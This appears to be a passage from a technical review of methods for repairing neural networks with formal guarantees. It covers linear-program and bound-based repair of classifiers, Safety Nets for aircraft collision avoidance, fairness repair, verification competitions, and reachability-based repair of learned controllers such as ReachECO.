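Their program first tries to verify the whole input set. If that fails, it cuts the set in half and tries each half. When it can't split a part any further, it takes a counterexample from that part and finds the node that contributes most to the violation. It replaces that node's output with a constant, checks the result, and adjusts the same node or others if necessary. At run time, a gate checks which part each input belongs to and selects the matching copy of the network.

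Suppose the program corrects the small network only on [2.25, 3], by setting the second node's output to 1. The network's output on that interval becomes x − 2, which is safe, and nothing changes below 2.25. But at x = 2.25 the network's output jumps from −0.25 to 0.25, much as a decoupled network's output can jump between regions.

The program may change only a limited number of nodes, a limited number of times, so each correction attempt ends, though not always with a repair. Over 587 tasks, Dong and colleagues report success rates of 98.5% for ACAS Xu, 94.8% for handwritten digits and 96.7% for small colour photographs. Repairs took two to seven minutes on average, and the repaired systems agreed with the originals on 97.5% of inputs. The verifier over-approximates, so the program may also correct parts that were already safe.

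Collision avoidance allows a stricter approach because the networks replace a table that contains the right advice for every encounter on a grid. A Safety Net stores the entries that the network gets wrong, and the system checks this smaller table before it uses the network.

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, built such systems for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. They checked all 53,792 grid points for each of the 40 horizontal networks and about four million for each of the nine vertical ones. The networks in the best designs had three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 nodes and reproduced at least 97% of the data. Together with the stored corrections, they took up almost a thousand times less space than the original horizontal table and over ten times less than the vertical one.

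This method is certain to finish because the grid is finite, and certain to succeed because a larger table of corrections can make up for any network's errors. It changes only the advice that was wrong.

The guarantee applies only at the grid points, however. Real measurements rarely fall exactly on a grid, so it covers them only if the system first rounds them to the nearest grid point. An earlier version of Safety Nets also had a guarantee between grid points. It divided the input space into boxes and stored the correct advice for every box on which a verifier couldn't confirm the network's advice. But the study of that version considered only one time to closest approach and kept both aircraft at fixed speeds.

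A Safety Net also requires the right answer at every grid point. Collision avoidance has a table of those answers, but most tasks do not. A repair method needs only a property that the network should satisfy.

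## How large a network can be repaired with a guarantee?

The limit depends mostly on how many inputs the guarantee has to cover. Tao and colleagues repaired an image classifier with 144 million parameters, but only for 50 listed images. Tao and Thakur (2024), in *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation*, repaired one with 52 million parameters for a very small box around each of 50 images. Several methods can enforce a property over a whole five-dimensional input set on the ACAS Xu networks, which have about 13,000 parameters. The largest network repaired with the general Max-SMT formula appears to be Cohen and Stricman's, which has 162 parameters.

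### What drives the cost

The computation a general SMT solver needs depends mainly on the number of free weights, each of which adds an unknown to the polynomial constraints. Freezing a weight removes its unknown, but the solver must still handle the branching in the ReLUs.

A linear program can handle far more unknown weights. The computation it needs also depends on the number of points it must constrain. A listed input is one point, so correcting 50 images among 1,000 classes takes about 50,000 constraints on the scores, regardless of the network's size. A region requires much more computation, because Sotoudeh and Thakur's method needs constraints at all of the region's key points.

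The amount of computation reachability analysis needs depends on the undecided ReLUs, which are on for some inputs in the set and off for others, because only these split the set into pieces. In the small network, the second node is undecided over [0, 3] but always on over [2.5, 3], so the narrower interval needs no splitting. Similarly, most of a large classifier's ReLUs can be decided over a tiny box around an image, while many can be undecided over a wide box in a network with only 300 ReLUs. This is probably why Yang and colleagues' two slow ACAS Xu repairs were the ones with large input sets.

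The table lists the largest networks from the main experiments, starting with the narrowest guarantees.

| Approach | Parameters | What the guarantee covers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear program, decoupled network (Sotoudeh and Thakur) | 728,000 | 752 listed images | 8.5 minutes |
| Linear program, original architecture (Tao and colleagues) | 144 million | 50 listed images | 32 to 61 minutes |
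| Linear bounds on the output (Tao and Thakur) | 52 million | A small box around each of 50 images | 11 minutes |
| Retraining with a verifier (Tao and Thakur) | 52 million | A small box around each of 50 images | 2 to 4 minutes |
| Linear program, original architecture (Tao and colleagues) | 150,000 | All blends of seven rotated images, for five digits | 59 seconds |
| Linear program, original architecture (Tao and colleagues) | 13,350 | The whole input sets of five ACAS Xu properties | 102 seconds |
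| Exact reachability and retraining (Yang and colleagues) | 13,000 | The whole input sets of the ACAS Xu properties | 7 seconds to 2 hours |
| Max-SMT with a few free weights (Cohen and Stricman) | 162 | The whole input sets of two properties, in two dimensions | Up to 10 minutes per trial |

The times come from different computers, so only large differences between them mean much.

### Keeping the original architecture

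Sotoudeh and Thakur make their constraints linear by giving the network a second set of weights. Tao and colleagues keep a single set and let the linear regions move, but use constraints to control how they move. Their program, APRNN, takes each input region as a list of corners and repairs the network in two stages.

The first stage makes the network affine on each region. The program picks a reference point for the region, records which ReLUs are active at that point, and requires every ReLU to be in the same state at all the corners. If a node's input has the same sign at every corner, and no earlier ReLU switches in between, then it has that sign throughout the region. The whole region therefore lies in one linear region of the new network.

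The second stage requires a permitted output at each corner, which now covers the whole region for the same reason as with key points.

Both stages use linear programs, each of which changes one layer's weights and the biases from that layer onwards, as in the repair of listed inputs. The first stage can run several programs in turn, each making a few more layers affine, so the finished repair may change weights in many layers. Every program minimises the change in the parameters and in the outputs at the corners.

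Suppose APRNN receives the small network's input set as two halves, [0, 1.5] and [1.5, 3], with 0 and 3 as the reference points. The second node must then be inactive on the left half and active on the right, so its input must be zero at 1.5. One solution moves the inner bias from −1 to −1.5. The output is then x up to 1.5 and 3 − x above that. It never falls below zero, so the second stage has nothing left to correct. But the repair raises every output above 1.5 by 1, when an increase of 0.5 at x = 3 would have been enough. If the two pieces had met at x = 1, the bend could have stayed there, and the second stage could have made a smaller repair.

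How the engineer divides the input set therefore affects the result and can determine whether the method finds a repair at all. If a linear program has no solution, no repair exists for those pieces, reference points and layers, but a different choice may work. APRNN can solve the earlier three-input example that a decoupled network cannot, because APRNN can move the inputs into different linear regions.

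The running time grows polynomially with the number of corners. This suits ACAS Xu, which has five inputs. Tao and colleagues repaired the network that violates φ₈ for that property and four others that apply to it. They cut the properties' input sets into 230 boxes and each box into 120 simplices, the five-dimensional counterparts of triangles. The repair took 102 seconds, and the repaired network provably satisfies all five properties on their whole input sets. Sotoudeh and Thakur's linear program had covered only ten two-dimensional slices of φ₈'s input set.

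Tao and colleagues do not report how much other advice this repair changed. They did check for side effects after a smaller repair of the same network, which covered only 24 boxes containing violations. That repair also corrected all 169,625 violating points they tested outside the boxes, but it made about 1.7 million (0.6%) of the 284 million previously safe points unsafe. Repairing the whole input set rules out new violations of this kind.

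Repair is much harder over high-dimensional input regions. The digit classifier in the table has 784 inputs, but each of its regions has only seven corners and therefore at most six dimensions. A box that lets every pixel vary a little has far too many corners for APRNN to list.

### What is a guarantee for listed inputs worth?

APRNN repaired a late layer in VGG19, the largest network in the table, and in the smaller ResNet152 so that each would classify 50 listed images correctly. It did this once for photographs that classifiers often get wrong and once for photographs with artificial fog. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 0.02 to 1.33 percentage points.

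A lookup table is a much simpler method that gives the same guarantee. It stores the listed images with their correct labels and overrides the network whenever one of them appears. Tao and colleagues also tested this method on digit classifiers, where it took less than a second and changed no other answers. It would work just as well for a network of any size.

A linear program is worth using only if it also helps with similar inputs, but it does not guarantee that it will. Tao and colleagues corrected 100 foggy digits on three networks that classify digits. Accuracy rose by 19 to 32 points on 9,000 other foggy digits and fell by 1.3 to 2.7 points on clean ones. The lookup table changed neither accuracy. After the fog repairs, ResNet152 and VGG19 also did better, by 19 and 23 points, on the same 50 photographs in lighter or heavier fog.

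Like the lookup table, Fu and Li's patches corrected only the listed digits in these tests, but they required far more computation. Correcting 100 digits on the largest of the three classifiers took over four hours. In another test, patching 500 linear regions increased a network from 150,000 parameters to 318 million, and classifying one image then took a minute. Tao and colleagues also found that the patching program can return an incorrect network without warning if two inputs in the same linear region have conflicting requirements.

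### Bounds that depend on the new weights

Tao and Thakur's program, PREPARED, is designed to repair a network on a full box without listing its corners. It passes lower and upper bounds through the network while the weights are still unknown, then looks for the smallest parameter change that brings the output bounds within the permitted range.

The awkward step is bounding wx, where w is an unknown weight and x can be anything from l to u. The largest possible value is either wl or wu, depending on the sign of w. PREPARED introduces an unknown V and requires V ≥ wl and V ≥ wu. Both constraints are linear because l and u are known numbers, and together they describe the upper bound exactly. Two constraints in the other direction give the lower bound.

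ReLUs are easier. The upper bound on a ReLU's output must be at least zero and at least the upper bound on its input, which is again exact. For the lower bound, PREPARED multiplies the input's lower bound by a constant between 0 and 1, chosen in advance. The resulting bound is always valid but can be loose.

By the next layer, the bounds depend on the unknown weights, so another free weight would create a product of unknowns. PREPARED therefore freezes the weights of the later layers and changes only their biases. It can also leave the early layers unchanged and bound their outputs with an ordinary verification tool. The linear program then describes only the last few layers, which lets the method handle large networks.

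In the small network, let v be the weight inside the second node, which is currently 1. The first node outputs at least 0 and the second at most 3v − 1, so the lower bound on y is −2(3v − 1). Requiring this bound to be at least −0.5 gives v ≤ 5/12. Lowering v to 5/12 is the smallest total change that meets the constraints, but lowering it to 11/12 would have made the network safe. The output at x = 3 rises to 2.5, whereas v = 11/12 would give −0.5. The bounds are loose for the same reason as ordinary interval bounds. Splitting the input set in half, with the ReLU constant set to 1, would reduce the overcorrection to v = 2/3.

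PREPARED is therefore incomplete, and it may change a network more than necessary. For properties that accept several alternatives, such as either of two advisories, it uses a mixed-integer program, which can take longer to solve than a linear program.

Tao and Thakur tested PREPARED on 423 cases from the 2022 verification competition in which a network violated a property. It repaired every case in 45 seconds or less. With a limit of ten minutes, a loop of gradient training and verification repaired 185, and a loop that used APRNN repaired 117. When each network had to satisfy all its properties at once, PREPARED succeeded in 62 of 66 cases. The competition supplies no data for measuring accuracy, so these results don't show whether the repaired networks were still useful; a network that always gave the same permitted output would have counted as a success.

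The tests on image classifiers did measure accuracy. The goal was to repair two networks, with 17 and 52 million parameters, so that each correctly classified 50 foggy images and every image in a small box around each one. PREPARED succeeded for all 50 on both networks. Accuracy fell from 79.2% to 75.3% on the smaller network and from 28.9% to 28.2% on the larger, which had to learn a much harder set of classes.

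Tao and Thakur also tried retraining, combining a verifier with each of two training methods designed to make networks easy to verify. Both combinations repaired all 50 boxes on each network in less time than PREPARED, but they reduced the smaller network's accuracy to about 57% and the larger one's to between 20% and 21%. At this size, the linear program's advantage over retraining is that it preserves more accuracy.

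Two features of the experiment made a guarantee easier to reach. Both networks came from earlier work on certified training, which keeps output bounds tight, and a normally trained network of the same size could be much harder to repair. The boxes were also tiny. Ordinary image files store colours in steps of 1/255. The smaller network's boxes let each colour value change by at most half a step, so the only ordinary image in each box was the one at its centre. The larger network's boxes allowed one full step in either direction.

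### Transformers and language models

Tao and Thakur also repaired a transformer, a 12-layer version of the language model BERT that classifies sentences as positive or negative. They required its answer to stay correct when the numbers representing a sentence changed by up to 0.0001. The verifier could handle only 66 sentences at that setting, and the original network already passed on 60 of them. After about 16 minutes of repair with PREPARED, the network passed on all 66, and its accuracy fell from 84.1% to 83.5%.

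For changes of up to 0.0005, the verifier could handle 26 sentences. The network passed on 24 of them before the repair and on all 26 afterwards, with an accuracy of 82.4%. The loop with ordinary gradient training did worse than no repair, producing a network that passed on 52 of the 66 sentences and 23 of the 26.

The guarantee covers each listed sentence and a region around it. But the region contains only small changes to the numbers that encode the words, and replacing a word with a synonym will usually change those numbers by much more than 0.0005. Neither this guarantee nor the one that Hsu and colleagues give for text classifiers covers every way of rewording a sentence.

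Chatbots pose another problem, because someone must first define the property to guarantee. For a sentiment classifier with two scores, "the positive score must be higher" is a linear inequality, but no such inequality describes a harmful answer several paragraphs long. Tao and Thakur acknowledge that formal safety properties for chatbots may be difficult or impossible to write. An engineer can list prompts with acceptable answers instead, but then the guarantee again covers only the listed prompts, as a lookup table would.

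### Repairing the last layer for fairness

*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* avoids much of the computation by using its solver only on the last layer. The fairness property requires a network to make the same decision for people who differ only in protected attributes, such as race or age. In each experiment, the guarantee covers 100 people from the training data and everyone who counts as similar to them.

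The program, ProF, first trains the earlier layers so that similar people produce similar values at the last layer. The solver then has to give everyone in a group the same decision, either yes or no, which requires one binary unknown per group. The number of these unknowns depends on how many people are on the list, not on the size of the network.

Tighter bounds also allow a repair to change the weights less. In one worked example, two hidden nodes feed an output of 1 − 0.1h₁ − 0.1h₂, which must not become negative. Bounding each node separately gives a maximum of 14 for each, so h₁ + h₂ could be 28. If the two weights stay equal, they have to shrink from −0.1 to about −0.036. ProF tracks how both nodes depend on the same inputs, which lowers the limit on the sum to 19.6 and allows weights of about −0.051. The true maximum of the sum is 16, which would allow weights of −0.0625.

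Across nine combinations of dataset and protected attribute, an average of 9.2% of the listed people had someone similar who received a different decision before the repair, and none did afterward. The repairs took 18 seconds on average and lowered accuracy by 2.3 percentage points. Across the full datasets, the share of people affected fell from 10.6% to 0.43%, but the guarantee doesn't cover this measured improvement.

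### What can verifiers check now?

Retraining a network until it passes a verifier only works if the verifier can handle that network. The annual verification competition gives some idea of that limit. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked seven tools on 25 benchmarks. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues ranked 13 tools. α,β-CROWN won overall in both years and entered every benchmark. It handles convolutional networks, networks with shortcut connections between layers, and transformers.

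The 2026 benchmarks include a vision transformer and VGG16, a close relative of VGG19. The best tool on each benchmark receives 100 points however many cases it solves, so a tool with a high score may still have failed on many of them. On ACAS Xu, three tools solved every case, so the verifier is no longer the obstacle there.

Verifiers are still getting faster. A method that α,β-CROWN's developers described in 2025 discards parts of a problem early. It cut the running time by more than half when checking functions that certify a controller's stability. For larger networks and input sets, NNV's developers added a statistical method that scales better but gives only a probability that the property holds.

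Two changes to the 2026 competition also matter for repair. First, a counterexample now proves a violation only if it breaks the original property without any tolerance when the organisers run the network. If it needs a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ to meet the output condition, the tool still receives its points, but the result can't overrule another tool's proof. Such disputes are likely for repaired networks, which often end up exactly at the limit. Second, the competition's property language can now describe several networks at once. An engineer could use it to require a repaired network to stay close to the original across a whole region, not just on a test set.

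### Larger networks without a proof

Other methods use similar calculations but don't guarantee the repair. *VeRe* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses linear relaxation, the same kind of bound that verifiers use, to choose which neurons to change, and then optimises their parameters. It succeeded on all 36 of its safety repair tasks. *Provable Fairness Repair*, which shares some of its authors, lists *VeRe* among the methods without a guarantee. The bounds only guide the choice of neurons, so a separate verifier would have to prove that the repair is correct.

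*Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses no bounds. Its program, SHARPEN, estimates how much each layer contributes to a network's wrong answers, then does the same for the neurons in the layers with the highest estimates. The estimates approximate Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide the credit for a joint result among the contributors. An evolutionary search then tries many changes to the selected neurons and keeps the ones that work best.

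None of this requires the program to bound the outputs over a region, so neither the volume of the input set nor the number of undecided ReLUs limits it. The program does have to run the network many times on examples, but this is possible for much larger networks than a solver can handle. Sun and colleagues report that repair typically lowered accuracy by less than 2%, and that SHARPEN beat rival methods at removing hidden triggers, resisting adversarial images and reducing unfairness. However, to find the neurons associated with a hidden trigger, their procedure compares the faulty network with a clean one, which an engineer may not have.

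They count a repair as successful if the rate of bad behaviour on test data falls below a chosen threshold and accuracy stays within a chosen tolerance. Meeting these criteria can show that a fault has become rare, but not that it is gone, and an attacker would look for the remaining cases.

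## Can a controller be repaired when the danger arises many steps later?

The properties so far forbid certain outputs for certain inputs. That is often not enough for a controller, which chooses an action, observes the result and chooses again. Suppose a car is 3 metres behind another and closing at 40 metres per second. The cars will collide even under full braking, so no output is right for this input. The controller made its mistake earlier, when the car was still far enough back to slow down in time.

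Yang and colleagues avoided this difficulty with the rocket controllers because their properties directly specify which way the controller must act when the rocket tilts. Proving such a property shows that the controller acts as specified, but not that the rocket stays out of danger. Proving that the rocket stays out of danger requires analyzing how the system evolves over time.

### States from which it is too late

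In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues study a cruise controller that acts every 0.1 seconds. It can change the closing speed, the speed at which the car approaches the one in front, by up to 100 m/s², which is about ten times as hard as an ordinary car can brake. At a closing speed of v metres per second, the car therefore needs only v²/200 metres to match the other car's speed, or 8 metres at 40 metres per second.

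The unsafe set contains the states that count as harm, here a gap of zero or less. The losing set contains those states and every state from which harm will follow whatever the controller does. In this task, that means all states with a gap of v²/200 or less.

An engineer who knows the losing set can turn the problem back into one about single actions, because the controller only has to avoid actions that lead into it. But few systems have a simple formula for the losing set. Computing it can take far too long, and for a broad enough class of systems no algorithm can compute it exactly.

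### Repairing one state at a time

*Safe-by-Repair* (Santa Cruz, Ferlez and Shoukry, 2021) corrects a controller at one state where its action leads to an unsafe state. The method requires a two-level lattice network. This is a ReLU network that computes a list of affine functions, takes the minimum within each of several groups, and outputs the largest of these minima. Each affine function has its own row of weights, so the method can look up the row that produced the bad action. In an ordinary ReLU network, by contrast, the function on a linear region depends on weights in every layer.

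The program solves two convex optimisation problems, for which standard software reliably finds the best solution. The first finds the smallest change to the faulty row that leads to a safe state. The network might then select a different row, so the second adjusts the other rows until the network selects the repaired one. Limits on the size of the weights also bound how far the system can move in a given number of steps, which protects a set of starting states that a verifier has already found safe. These conditions are stricter than necessary, so the program may fail to find a repair even when one exists.

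In a simulation of a car moving at 0.3 metres per second, the two problems took 1.9 and 6.5 seconds to solve, and the repaired controller kept the car out of a forbidden zone. But the car was already a millimetre from the zone and heading towards it. Under the simulation's equations, it had to turn at at least 6.5 radians per second, about a full revolution every second, to stay out for the next two steps. A gentler turn would have been enough a little earlier. The guarantee for the other starting states was also weak, because it covered only seven steps, in which the car travels 2.1 centimetres, and the zone was more than two metres away.

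### Learning from individual runs

*Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020) looks further ahead by pairing the learned controller with a safety controller. The safety controller uses a model of the system to check whether each proposed action leaves some way to stay safe for a set number of steps, and substitutes another action if it doesn't. In a driving simulation, this took 0.39 seconds on average, but the car needed a new action every 0.03 seconds. Zhou and colleagues therefore train the learned controller on the substituted actions until it no longer needs the safety controller.

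Copying these actions can make a controller worse at its task. In one test, a car had to reach the top of a hill at low speed. The original controller took 83.8 steps on average but arrived too fast, while the retrained one arrived safely in 89.3. Zhou and colleagues then adjusted the safe runs to match the original controller's choices as closely as possible. Training on the adjusted runs reduced the average to 84.9 steps.

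The same adjustment helped in the driving simulation, where the car had to recover from a skid on a patch of ice. After Zhou and colleagues removed the ice, the controller trained on the unadjusted runs still steered inwards at that spot and briefly left its lane, while the one trained on the adjusted runs stayed in the lane.

Training stops when the safety controller doesn't intervene in any run of a batch, which was 20 runs in the hill test. Passing this test is weak evidence of safety, because a controller that fails in one run out of ten would pass a 20-run test about 12% of the time.

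*Causal Repair of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lu, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2023) searches for a repair directly in simulation. It divides the states of a similar hill-climbing task into 252 cells and treats the controller as a table that assigns one of 20 actions to each cell. The program tries random tables until one gets the car to the top in time, then moves the entries back towards the original controller's actions as long as the simulated run still succeeds. This second stage took 83 minutes with the faster of two search methods, and nearly all of that time was spent running the simulator.

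The repaired table differed from the original in 153 cells and got the car to the top within the limit of 110 steps. A run of at most 110 steps can visit at most 110 cells, so at least 43 of the changes did not affect it. The guarantee covers only one starting state, and Lu and colleagues note that the car may still fail from others.

### Following whole sets of states

Closed-loop reachability analysis covers all the starting states at once by passing a set of states through the controller and then the system's dynamics. It computes every action the controller might output for states in the set, then every state those actions might lead to, and repeats the process with the new set. It also covers the states reached between actions, when the system could briefly become unsafe.

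If none of these sets overlaps the unsafe set within T steps, the controller is safe for T steps from every starting state. If the set at one step also lies entirely within the set at the step before, later steps can't reach any new states, so the controller is safe forever.

Approximation is a greater problem across many steps than in a single pass through a network, because each step starts from the over-approximated set left by the last. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021) uses convex optimisation to bound the reachable sets for ordinary neural network controllers, and splits the starting set to keep the bounds tight. The bounds were ten times as tight as those of an earlier method and took half as long to compute.

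Kresse and colleagues remove one source of error by using controllers that divide the state space into a finite grid and give a single action throughout each cell. The analysis splits every set along the cell boundaries, so each piece has one known action and only the dynamics need to be approximated.

### How ReachECO works back from a failure

The repair program, ReachECO, is named after the engineering change orders that chip designers use to patch a finished circuit. It runs the forward analysis until some set of states is about to become unsafe, then tries other actions for that set. If none is safe, it goes back one step and looks for a different action there, but now the continuation has to be safe for two steps. Each further step back requires the continuation to be safe for one more step.

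Suppose the car starts 15 metres behind the other, closing at 40 metres per second, and the original controller never brakes. For simplicity, we follow this one state instead of a set, and full braking is the only alternative action. The table shows the gap in metres after each 0.1-second step.

| Controller | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, never brakes | 15 | 11 | 7 | 3 | Collision | |
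| First repair, brakes from step 2 | 15 | 11 | 7 | 3.5 | 1 | Collision |
| Second repair, brakes from step 1 | 15 | 11 | 7.5 | 5 | 3.5 | 3 |

The forward analysis first fails at step 3, where the gap is 3 metres. Braking there does not prevent the collision, so the program goes back to step 2, where the gap is 7 metres. From there the car can brake for two steps without a collision, and the program accepts this repair. When the forward analysis resumes, the car collides one step later. The program works back from step 4, but braking does not prevent the collision until it reaches step 1, where the gap is 11 metres. Braking from there leaves the cars 3 metres apart at the same speed. This agrees with the formula for the losing set, because the car needs 8 metres to match the other car's speed, which is more than the gap at step 2 but less than the gap at step 1.

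The first repair failed because the program looked only as far ahead as the original collision. To avoid repeating such attempts, it records a state as losing once it has shown that every alternative action there leads to harm. It then treats entering that state as a failure, without waiting for the collision. The record starts with only the unsafe set and grows during the repair.

The number of sets can grow quickly, so the program merges those that land in the same cell into a single box. The box may contain states that the system never reaches, which can cause a false alarm. When an analysis fails, the program repeats the previous step without merging. If the failure disappears, the program stops merging in that cell at that step.

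### Resolving conflicts

Each successful search produces a constraint on the controller. If the system reaches a certain set of states, the controller must choose one of the actions found safe there, and the same applies to the sets of states that follow.

These constraints can conflict because the controller has only one action per cell. In a driving task, for example, some states in a cell might require a left turn to avoid an obstacle, while others in the same cell require a right turn. The program gives all the constraints to a solver called CP-SAT, which looks for an action for each cell so that the controller satisfies every constraint and stays close to the original. The solver searches for the smallest change for up to a minute, and the program uses the best one found.

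If no choice of actions works, ReachECO goes further back in time from some of the conflicting sets and looks for earlier actions that avoid the conflict. It can't do this for constraints that begin at the first step, so if those conflict with one another, it stops and reports the result as unknown.

The finished repair is a patch that adds a stored correction to the controller's output when the state is in a changed cell, and adds zero otherwise. The program also removes changes in cells that the repaired controller never reaches, so it doesn't leave unused changes like those in Lu and colleagues' table.

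### What ReachECO guarantees

Kresse and colleagues prove that ReachECO is sound, meaning that any controller it returns is safe from every starting state for the number of steps checked, or forever if the reachable set has stopped growing. The proof assumes that the equations for the system's motion are correct, so it doesn't cover a real car that moves differently from those equations.

The proof that the search always ends relies on the grid. With finitely many cells and actions, there are only finitely many controllers to try. Each failure produces a constraint that the current controller violates, so the program can't return to that controller while it keeps the constraint. It sometimes drops older constraints to resolve a conflict, but never one that begins at the first step. Each time it drops constraints, it adds a new one that begins at the first step and is therefore permanent,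 so it can drop constraints only finitely many times.

Completeness requires the program to try every action at every step. When it does, ReachECO returns a safe controller if some controller on the same grid passes the reachability analysis for all T steps, provided CP-SAT always finds a solution when one exists. The theorem gives no guarantee if every safe controller fails the analysis.

Trying every sequence of actions is rarely practical. With 11 possible actions, there are about 285 billion sequences of 11 steps, and some cruise-control repairs required looking at least that far ahead. Kresse and colleagues therefore also prove that it is enough to try the actions of one controller that passes the analysis.

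### Results on three tasks

Certification covers either the whole starting set or none of it. For cruise control, the set contained about 96% of the states in which the car is approaching from less than 100 metres away and can still avoid a collision. For the results in the table, ReachECO was not given the losing set in advance.

| Task | Unsafe runs in tests before repair | Certified before | Certified after | Cells changed | Time |
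|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 12% to 33% | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 153 on average | 19 seconds on average |
| Spacecraft docking | 0%, 0% and 24% | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 5, 0 and 3,309 | 15 to 65 minutes |
| Car with two obstacles | 0% | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 39 | 42 seconds |

After repair, all five cruise controllers were provably safe forever, and none collided in 1,000 test runs. Their average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861, mainly because they avoided the large penalty for collisions.

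Repair was much faster when the program had information about the losing set. With starting gaps of up to 30 metres, repair took 163 seconds on average when the program recorded no losing states, 29 seconds when it recorded them as it went, and 3 seconds when it had the exact formula for the set. Without the formula, letting it try only full braking reduced the time to 5 seconds. The 19-second repairs in the table also used this shortcut, which works because braking is always the safest action in this task.

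Kresse and colleagues also compared ReachECO with retraining. When it had the exact losing set, ReachECO took 2 seconds and changed the action in 8% of states. Retraining the same controllers until they passed verification took 25 seconds and changed the action in 97% of states. For ReLU controllers, a similar loop of retraining and verification took about half an hour and changed the action in 48% of states. However, the average change in the ReLU controllers' actions was no larger than ReachECO's, because the individual changes were smaller.

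Fu and Li's patches changed only 1.2% of one ReLU controller's actions. That controller was already safer than most of the others, and the verifier couldn't analyse the patched network, so this repair has no proof.

Docking is a harder task to verify. The spacecraft must obey a speed limit that falls as it approaches the dock, and the analysis ran for more than 850 steps. In a 2025 verification competition, no tool certified the task's full starting region for even 40 steps, and Kresse and colleagues used a larger region. Most of the repairs were simple, though, as the program had to go back a step only 21 times.

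A naive patch would correct every cell from which the spacecraft could break the speed limit in one step, whether or not the spacecraft ever reaches that cell. It would need at least 87,000 to 120,000 small lookup tables per controller, while ReachECO's patches needed 50, none and about 6,400. The 6,400-table patch is nearly as large as the original controller, even though it changes less than 0.001% of the cells.

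The car had no accidents in 1,000 test runs before the repair, but the analysis found a possible collision after three steps. Some of the cells ReachECO changed lie in areas the test runs almost never visited. The results don't show whether the tests missed a rare danger there or the approximations produced a false alarm.

### What about ordinary ReLU controllers?

Kresse and colleagues tested ReachECO only on differentiable weightless controllers. Gradient descent can train these controllers, but once trained, each is a Boolean circuit. It compares each measurement with a list of thresholds, passes the yes-or-no results through layers of small lookup tables, and counts the ones in the output to choose an action. The thresholds create the grid that ReachECO depends on. Because the circuit counts in whole numbers, it avoids the rounding errors of floating-point networks.

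A ReLU controller usually gives a slightly different action for each state, so it has no cells with a single action to correct. An engineer could divide the state space into a grid and let each cell either keep the network's output or replace it with a fixed action. The number of choices would again be finite, but the theorems as stated don't cover this case. The analysis would also have to bound the network's outputs at every step, which would cause more false alarms, and the verifier would have to handle the network and the patch together.

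It may be easier to train a circuit controller from the start. Earlier work by two of the team found that such controllers performed about as well as conventional networks, even on a simulated humanoid robot. But the grid grows very quickly as measurements are added. The docking controllers use only four measurements, with 161 thresholds each, and their grid already has almost 690 million cells. ReachECO needs to examine only the cells the system might reach, but Kresse and colleagues still describe handling systems with more dimensions as the most important remaining challenge.
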